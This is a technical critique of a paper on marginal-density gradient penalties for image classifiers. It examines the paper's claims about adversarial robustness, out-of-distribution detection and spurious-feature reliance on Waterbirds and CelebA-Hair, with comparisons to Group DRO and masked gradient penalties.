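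| Dataset | Score matching, ordinary | Score matching, AutoAttack | Marginal penalty, ordinary | Marginal penalty, PGD | Marginal penalty, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Tiny ImageNet | 46.12% | 11.94% | 49.58% | 17.74% | 16.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.17% | 15.47% | 80.86% | 25.30% | 24.42% |
| SVHN | 92.71% | 16.30% | 93.08% | 25.50% | 24.91% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack was only about one point lower than under PGD, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain much of the improvement over score matching. The results show which of the two methods did better under the same attack, but they are reported without a norm or perturbation budget, so we can't compare them with robust accuracies from other work. The comparison also doesn't include a logit-gradient penalty or adversarial training.

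Yang and colleagues themselves recommend adversarial training for defence against attacks when there is enough computing power. They present their penalty as a method for a wider range of problems, including the spurious correlations that the next section covers.

### Do ordinary gradient penalties overlook other classes?

Yang and colleagues argue that their method works better because the logit-gradient penalty constrains only the correct class's logit. For a photograph of a dog, the penalty limits how sharply the dog logit responds to the pixels but ignores the cat logit. If a faint ripple in the fur strongly raises the cat logit, an attacker can exploit it. Training does penalise the cat logit's gradient on photographs of cats, but nothing forces the logit to be as smooth on photographs of dogs.

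This is a fair criticism of a penalty on one logit, but it doesn't apply to gradient penalties in general. Ross and Doshi-Velez, whom they cite for the baseline, penalised the loss gradient. Since the class probabilities add up to 1, we can write this gradient as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The sum includes every wrong class, weighted by its probability. For example, suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and brightening one pixel of a dog photograph raises the dog logit at a rate of 0.1 and the cat logit at a rate of 5. The size of each gradient at that pixel then depends on the probability of "cat" as follows.

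| Probability of "cat" | Dog logit gradient | Marginal gradient | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.55 | 2.45 |

The marginal gradient and the loss gradient both reflect the steep cat logit only when the network is unsure. The marginal penalty therefore misses steep logits, much as the logit penalty does, on images that the network confidently gets right, which may be most of the training set by the end of training.

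Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a penalty that doesn't depend on the correct label at all. They called it "certainty sensitivity". It replaces the true label in the cross-entropy with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes and penalises the gradient of the result, which works out as

$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \nabla_x z_j$$

This is the marginal gradient minus the average logit gradient. Adding the same function to every logit changes both terms by the same amount, so a network can't avoid the penalty by shifting its logits. In the two-pixel classifier from the section on density, where the logits always average zero, the difference equals the marginal gradient. So a penalty that doesn't use the correct label and lacks the main loophole of the marginal density was available years earlier. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the ordinary loss-gradient penalty for their main experiments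 because it gave the best robustness.

### How fair was the baseline?

Yang and colleagues' baseline penalises the norm of the correct class's logit gradient, so their experiments don't test Ross and Doshi-Velez's method of penalising the loss gradient. The marginal gradient differs from the logit gradient by exactly the loss gradient. If the marginal penalty works mainly because it includes the loss gradient, penalising the loss gradient alone might work just as well or better. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, such a penalty came within a few points of adversarial training on ImageNet, so the missing baseline could be strong.

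Yang and colleagues' choice of penalty strengths is also a problem. On BlockMNIST, they tried the logit-gradient and marginal penalties with the same range of coefficients, from 5 to 50, and concluded that the marginal penalty gave the better trade-off. Testing a range is better than testing a single setting, but equal coefficients don't make the two penalties equally strong, because the gradients they act on can differ in size. Yang and colleagues also give no rule for choosing the coefficient and don't report a similar range for CIFAR-100.

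On CIFAR-100, the logit-gradient penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 by 2.4 points. These small changes suggest that the penalty may have been too weak, and a larger coefficient might have closed part of the gap. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose their coefficient by a rule that could be applied to each method separately. They trained networks at many penalty strengths, discarded those that kept less than 97% of the ordinary validation accuracy, and picked the one that did best on FGSM examples made for another network.

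### Detecting unfamiliar images

A density model might also help recognise images unlike those in the training set (out-of-distribution detection). Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the networks' outputs could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs and from the house numbers in SVHN. They report the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than a random image from the other dataset. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

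| Training | CIFAR-100, label's logit | SVHN, label's logit | CIFAR-100, all logits | SVHN, all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.511 | 0.531 |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 0.345 | 0.419 | 0.538 | 0.570 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.372 | 0.339 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| Marginal penalty, efficient | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.510 | 0.590 |

They conclude that their penalty significantly improves detection, but the figures don't support this. Every score based on the label's logit is below 0.5, so the detector ranks images in the wrong order more often than not. With the detector's decisions reversed, the ordinary network would score 0.782 on CIFAR-100 and the efficient version of the marginal penalty only 0.622, so the penalty has moved the scores closer to chance. It is also unclear which logit counts as the label's for a house number, since house numbers don't belong to any of the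 ten CIFAR-10 classes.

With all the logits, the marginal penalty is slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on SVHN, and no score exceeds 0.59. This isn't surprising, because a detector needs the density to be high for familiar images and low for others, while the penalty tends to flatten it.

### Why doesn't training just flatten the density?

A network could reduce the marginal penalty to zero without changing its predictions by subtracting the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits from every logit. The robust accuracies show that training did more than this, because an attack's success depends on the differences between logits, which the subtraction doesn't change. If the CIFAR-100 network had only shifted its logits, its true robust accuracy at 2/255 would have stayed at about 11%.

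The leakage results are less informative, because the null block in BlockMNIST can raise all the logits equally without affecting the prediction. Flattening the density would remove the null block's attribution from this effect, which would improve the leakage score without changing how the network classifies any image. Some of the 38% reduction could have come from this, or from smaller logits.

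One plausible reason why training doesn't rely on the shortcut alone is that a network can't easily compute it. The last layer only forms weighted sums, and a weighted sum can't reproduce the logarithm of summed exponentials. In the two-pixel classifier, with logits $a \cdot x$ and $-a \cdot x$, adding the same weighted sum $b \cdot x$ to both logits changes the marginal gradient to

$$(2p-1)\,a + b$$

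where $p$ is the probability of the first class. Choosing $b = -a$ makes the density nearly flat where the network is sure of the first class, but doubles the gradient to $-2a$ where it is sure of the second. No choice of $b$ flattens both sides, whereas making $a$ smaller reduces the gradient everywhere and also makes the logit difference less sensitive to the pixels. A deep network could use its hidden layers to build a suitable curved function, so this obstacle makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't rule it out.

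To find out how much training uses the shortcut, one could measure the margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x)$$

Dividing the margin $m(x)$ by the $L_2$ norm of its gradient gives a first-order estimate of how far an attacker has to move the image to change the answer. If the margin is 2 and its gradient has a norm of 4, the estimated distance is 0.5. Adding the same function to all the logits doesn't change this distance, and neither does multiplying them all by 5. If the marginal penalty made the density much flatter on test images but left the typical distance the same, training would have taken the shortcut of flattening the density without making the classifier's decisions more stable. If the distance also grew, the penalty would have made those decisions more stable.

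Yang and colleagues don't report this measurement, and their other tests can't replace it. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that the logit gradients and the implicit density changed less in models trained with their penalty than in models trained with most alternatives. They also removed the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked most and least important and compared the changes in the logits. A shift common to all the logits can affect all of these results. Srinivas and Fleuret warned against this kind of pixel-removal test because it measures the implicit density rather than the classifier.

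Repeating the measurement on a network trained with a loss-gradient penalty, with the penalty's coefficient tuned separately, would show whether smoothing the marginal density adds anything. The loss-gradient penalty already takes every class into account, and shifting all the logits by the same amount does not reduce it. If it produced equal distances at the same ordinary accuracy, robustness to attacks would not be a reason to smooth the marginal density.

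## Do gradient penalties reduce reliance on spurious features?

A gradient penalty limits how strongly a network responds to tiny changes in the pixels, but changing a spurious feature, such as a background from lake to meadow, requires large changes. Yang and colleagues nevertheless expect their penalty to suppress spurious features, because the attributions of these features should vary from image to image. They tested the penalty on CelebA-Hair, where hair colour correlates with gender, and on Waterbirds, where the type of bird correlates with the background.

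Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. *SAGE* (2026) gives the number of training images in each:

| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA-Hair group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond man | 1,387 |

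Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. One of Yang and colleagues' ordinary networks labelled 92.1% of blond women and 99.7% of dark-haired men correctly, but only 23.6% of blond men.

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. In CelebA, gender is a much weaker predictor of hair colour, because only 24% of the women are blond, so a network has to use the hair as well.

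### Why a large cue can survive the penalty

A network can rely on the background even when its gradient with respect to the background pixels is zero. Suppose the background's average brightness is 0.4 in every land image and 0.6 in every water image, and the waterbird logit rises by 2 as this brightness goes from 0.45 to 0.55 but is constant outside that range. The gradient on the background is then zero for every training image, although replacing land with water raises the logit by 2.

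A gradient penalty can favour a spurious feature when changing that feature alters the image more than changing the real one, because a larger change needs a smaller gradient to move a logit by the same amount. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixels. Changing a landbird into a waterbird moves the image by an $L_2$ distance of 5, changing land into water moves it by 20, and the two changes affect different pixels. The score has to be 2 higher for a waterbird on water than for a landbird on land.

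The smallest gradient that produces the required rise in score has a norm of 0.097, and 94% of the rise comes from the background. If the score rises from −1 for a landbird on land to 1 for a waterbird on water, a waterbird on land scores −0.88, so the classifier mislabels it as a landbird. The loss on images with mismatched backgrounds discourages this reliance on the background, but they make up only 5% of the training images.

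In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found a similar effect in linear regression on normally distributed data. Adversarial training with an $L_1$ or $L_2$ budget increased reliance on spurious features. With an $L_\infty$ budget, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the non-spurious ones. They also showed that a spurious correlation can improve robustness to attacks if it still holds in the test data, so higher robust accuracy doesn't imply less reliance on the background.

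By the same reasoning, a penalty might help when the spurious cue is smaller than the intended one. CelebA-Hair should be the easier case, because hair covers a large area and differs strongly in brightness between blond and dark, while many signs of gender are finer. A penalty might also help when training gives every group equal weight, because the background then no longer predicts the label overall, and using it raises the penalty without lowering the loss much.

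*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies further conditions under which training with $L_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on spurious features. This can happen when the spurious features correlate only moderately with the label, or even when the correlation is extreme, if the features that belong to the label are easy to learn.

### Results on hair colour and birds

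Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34s on both datasets. The first two columns give worst-group accuracy with its spread, and the last two give overall accuracy.

| Training | CelebA-Hair, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.90 ± 8.69% | 62.90 ± 0.10% | 94.90% | 87.70% |
| Group DRO | 59.44 ± 5.98% | 63.60 ± 0.17% | 94.96% | 87.60% |
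| Score matching | 59.78 ± 7.56% | 58.19 ± 1.55% | 93.46% | 85.64% |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 82.66 ± 3.63% | 58.18 ± 1.22% | 92.12% | 85.50% |
| Marginal penalty | 85.62 ± 5.36% | 63.78 ± 2.83% | 92.30% | 86.48% |
| Marginal penalty and Group DRO | 82.98 ± 4.69% | 73.82 ± 2.27% | 93.62% | 90.52% |

On CelebA-Hair, both gradient penalties raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points. The marginal penalty, which smooths the density summed over all classes, did 3 points better than the logit-gradient penalty, but this gap is smaller than the spread in either penalty's results. On Waterbirds, the logit-gradient penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 5 points, and the marginal penalty left it roughly unchanged. The difference between the datasets fits the argument about size, since the background in Waterbirds is usually a larger cue than the bird.

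Yang and colleagues say that combining their penalty with Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, improves the results further. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 points on Waterbirds but fell by 2.6 points on CelebA-Hair, a drop that is within the spread.

Although the penalty's formula uses no group labels, Yang and colleagues used them to reweight each training batch to have the same number of images from every group, so their results don't show that the penalty can deal with an unknown spurious feature. They also trained the penalised networks with a different learning rate from the ordinary and Group DRO networks, which could explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the score-matching networks apparently had the same settings as the penalised ones and reached only 59.78% on CelebA-Hair.

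### How strong was the Group DRO baseline?

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds and studied Group DRO on both datasets. Group DRO minimises the average loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the set of training images in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights so they add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to them.

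Giving rare groups more weight in the loss fails if the network memorises the training set, because once the loss is close to zero on every group, changing these weights has almost no effect. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' networks classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but did much worse on new images from the rare groups.

A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters and stopping after a single pass through the data each prevented memorisation, but neither helped without Group DRO. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA-Hair.

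A further adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ images. Small groups get a larger addition because they are easier to memorise. With $C = 2$, the best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. All but the last row come from Sagawa and colleagues, who used the larger ResNet-50.

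| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA-Hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong parameter penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, one pass through the data | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Equal sampling from every group, tuned | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Group DRO, as run by Yang and colleagues | 63.6% | 59.4% |

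Yang and colleagues' baseline is almost 30 points below the tuned version on both datasets. They trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA-Hair, the same lengths that Sagawa and colleagues used to show how Group DRO fails. The smaller network may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

A more recent test also gives a higher figure on Waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists accuracies of 82.2% and 94.8% for Group DRO. The lower figure must be for the worst group, because worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average.

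The weak baseline undermines the claim that the marginal penalty beats Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the penalty alone is 28 points below tuned Group DRO, and the combination is 18 points below. On CelebA-Hair, the penalty's 85.62% is close to tuned Group DRO's 88.9%, but also to the 83.3% that Sagawa and colleagues got from equal sampling without a gradient penalty.

The gain over ordinary training on CelebA-Hair is still large. The gradient penalty may prevent memorisation, much as the parameter penalty does in Group DRO, which would let the balanced batches take effect. One could test this by training networks on the same balanced batches, tuning the parameter penalty and stopping time, and checking whether adding a gradient penalty gives any further gain.

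### Masking the irrelevant pixels

If someone knows which pixels shouldn't matter, the penalty can apply to those alone. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask $A$ that is 1 for each irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere:

$$L = -\sum_n \log p_{n,y_n} + \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

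The index $n$ runs over images, $d$ over pixels and $k$ over classes. The first term is cross-entropy, the second penalises gradients inside the mask, and the third keeps the parameters small. The second term disappears if the mask is all zeros and becomes an ordinary gradient penalty on the whole image if the mask is all ones.

The gradient of the summed log-probabilities equals the "certainty sensitivity" from the last section multiplied by minus the number of classes, so flattening the network's marginal density isn't enough to satisfy this penalty.

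Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a random corner of each digit. In training, the shade depends on the digit, so every 3 has one shade and every 7 another. In the test images, the shade is random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares masked, test accuracy matched the network's result on plain MNIST, about 96%.

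The penalty can work when only a few images have masks. On a toy dataset where either of two rules gave the right answer, Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules by including 50 masked images, 0.2% of the data, in every batch. Choosing the penalty's strength is harder, because validation images may contain the same misleading cue as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend making the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy.

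They also propose a method for when nobody knows what to mask. It trains one network, masks the pixels where that network's gradients are largest, trains a second network with this mask, and so on. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, though later networks began to use the squares again. A person still has to decide which network uses the right features.

Masks suit Waterbirds well because the original bird photographs come with outlines of the birds. CelebA-Hair is a poor fit for masks because hair itself can indicate gender, and masking it would remove the feature the network is supposed to use.

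### Controlling the gradient across a neighbourhood

A mask doesn't solve the problem of a logit that is flat at the training images but rises between them. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest masked gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image:

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert\, m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \,\big\rVert_2$$

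The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels, and $\xi$ is a change that affects only those pixels. The neighbourhood can be large because the relevant pixels stay fixed. If the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta$ in this neighbourhood, changing the irrelevant pixels by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. In the brightness example, the penalty would detect the rise if the neighbourhood extended past 0.45.

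Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes, Adv-R4 searches with a method like PGD, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper bound by tracking the range of possible values through every layer.

As described, however, these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. A linear network that relied heavily on the background would have a constant gradient, so its penalty would be zero. To match the formula, the method would also have to penalise the gradient's size.

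The method was tested on six datasets, which do not include Waterbirds or CelebA-Hair. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to skin images, and Decoy IMDB adds misleading words to film reviews. ISIC contains real skin photographs, and about half of the benign cases include coloured patches. The plant dataset has distracting backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the strongest of the three approximations in the last column.

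| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Best neighbourhood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.39% | 85.43% | 94.70% (Cert-R4) |
| Decoy DERM | 48.39% | 68.32% | 78.11% (Cert-R4) |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1% | 64.72% | 83.02% (Adv-R4) |
| ISIC | 51.66% | 63.00% | 78.15% (Rand-R4) |
| Plant | 52.53% | 64.80% | 82.25% (Cert-R4) |

On the sixth dataset, Salient ImageNet, the score for sensitivity to relevant pixels compared with irrelevant ones rose from 51.56 with the older penalty to 68.51 with Adv-R4.

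The gain over Ross and colleagues' penalty ranges from 9 points on Decoy MNIST to 18 on Decoy IMDB. However, the spreads are often wide (12 points for Adv-R4 on Decoy IMDB), and no approximation is best throughout. On ISIC, Cert-R4 reached 71.52 ± 9.2%, about the same as the 70.91% of an earlier method that combines the masked penalty with limits on how far the output can move.

### What each approach needs to know

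| Approach | Information about the spurious feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty on the whole image | None in the formula, but Yang and colleagues balanced the groups |
| Group DRO or equal sampling | A group label for every training image |
| Masked gradient penalty | The location of irrelevant pixels in at least some images |

Group labels do not have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which split CelebA-Hair into 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%, versus 86.7% with the correct labels.

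But Group DRO needs training examples that break the spurious correlation. When *Automated Background Swapping* removed both rare groups from the Waterbirds training set, the lower of Group DRO's two accuracies fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Masked penalties can work without such examples, as they did on Decoy MNIST, where every training image had the misleading shade.

The quality of the masks matters more than their number. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on a fifth of the training images could be enough, and that masks slightly too small did little harm. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also covered relevant pixels.

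Methods that train without group labels often still need them to choose settings. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists four that use group-labelled validation images and calls simple balancing a strong baseline. Choosing settings with these labels can be noisy when a group is small. The CelebA-Hair validation set has 182 images of blond men, so one image changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

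*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) reports state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy without labels for the spurious feature. Its method penalises the classifier's sensitivity to the coordinates of a learned representation instead of to pixels. This could help when the spurious feature covers much of the image, because changing the background of a bird photo from water to land alters thousands of pixels but may be only a small change in the representation. The representation has to separate the background from the bird, though, or the penalty will reduce the classifier's reliance on both.
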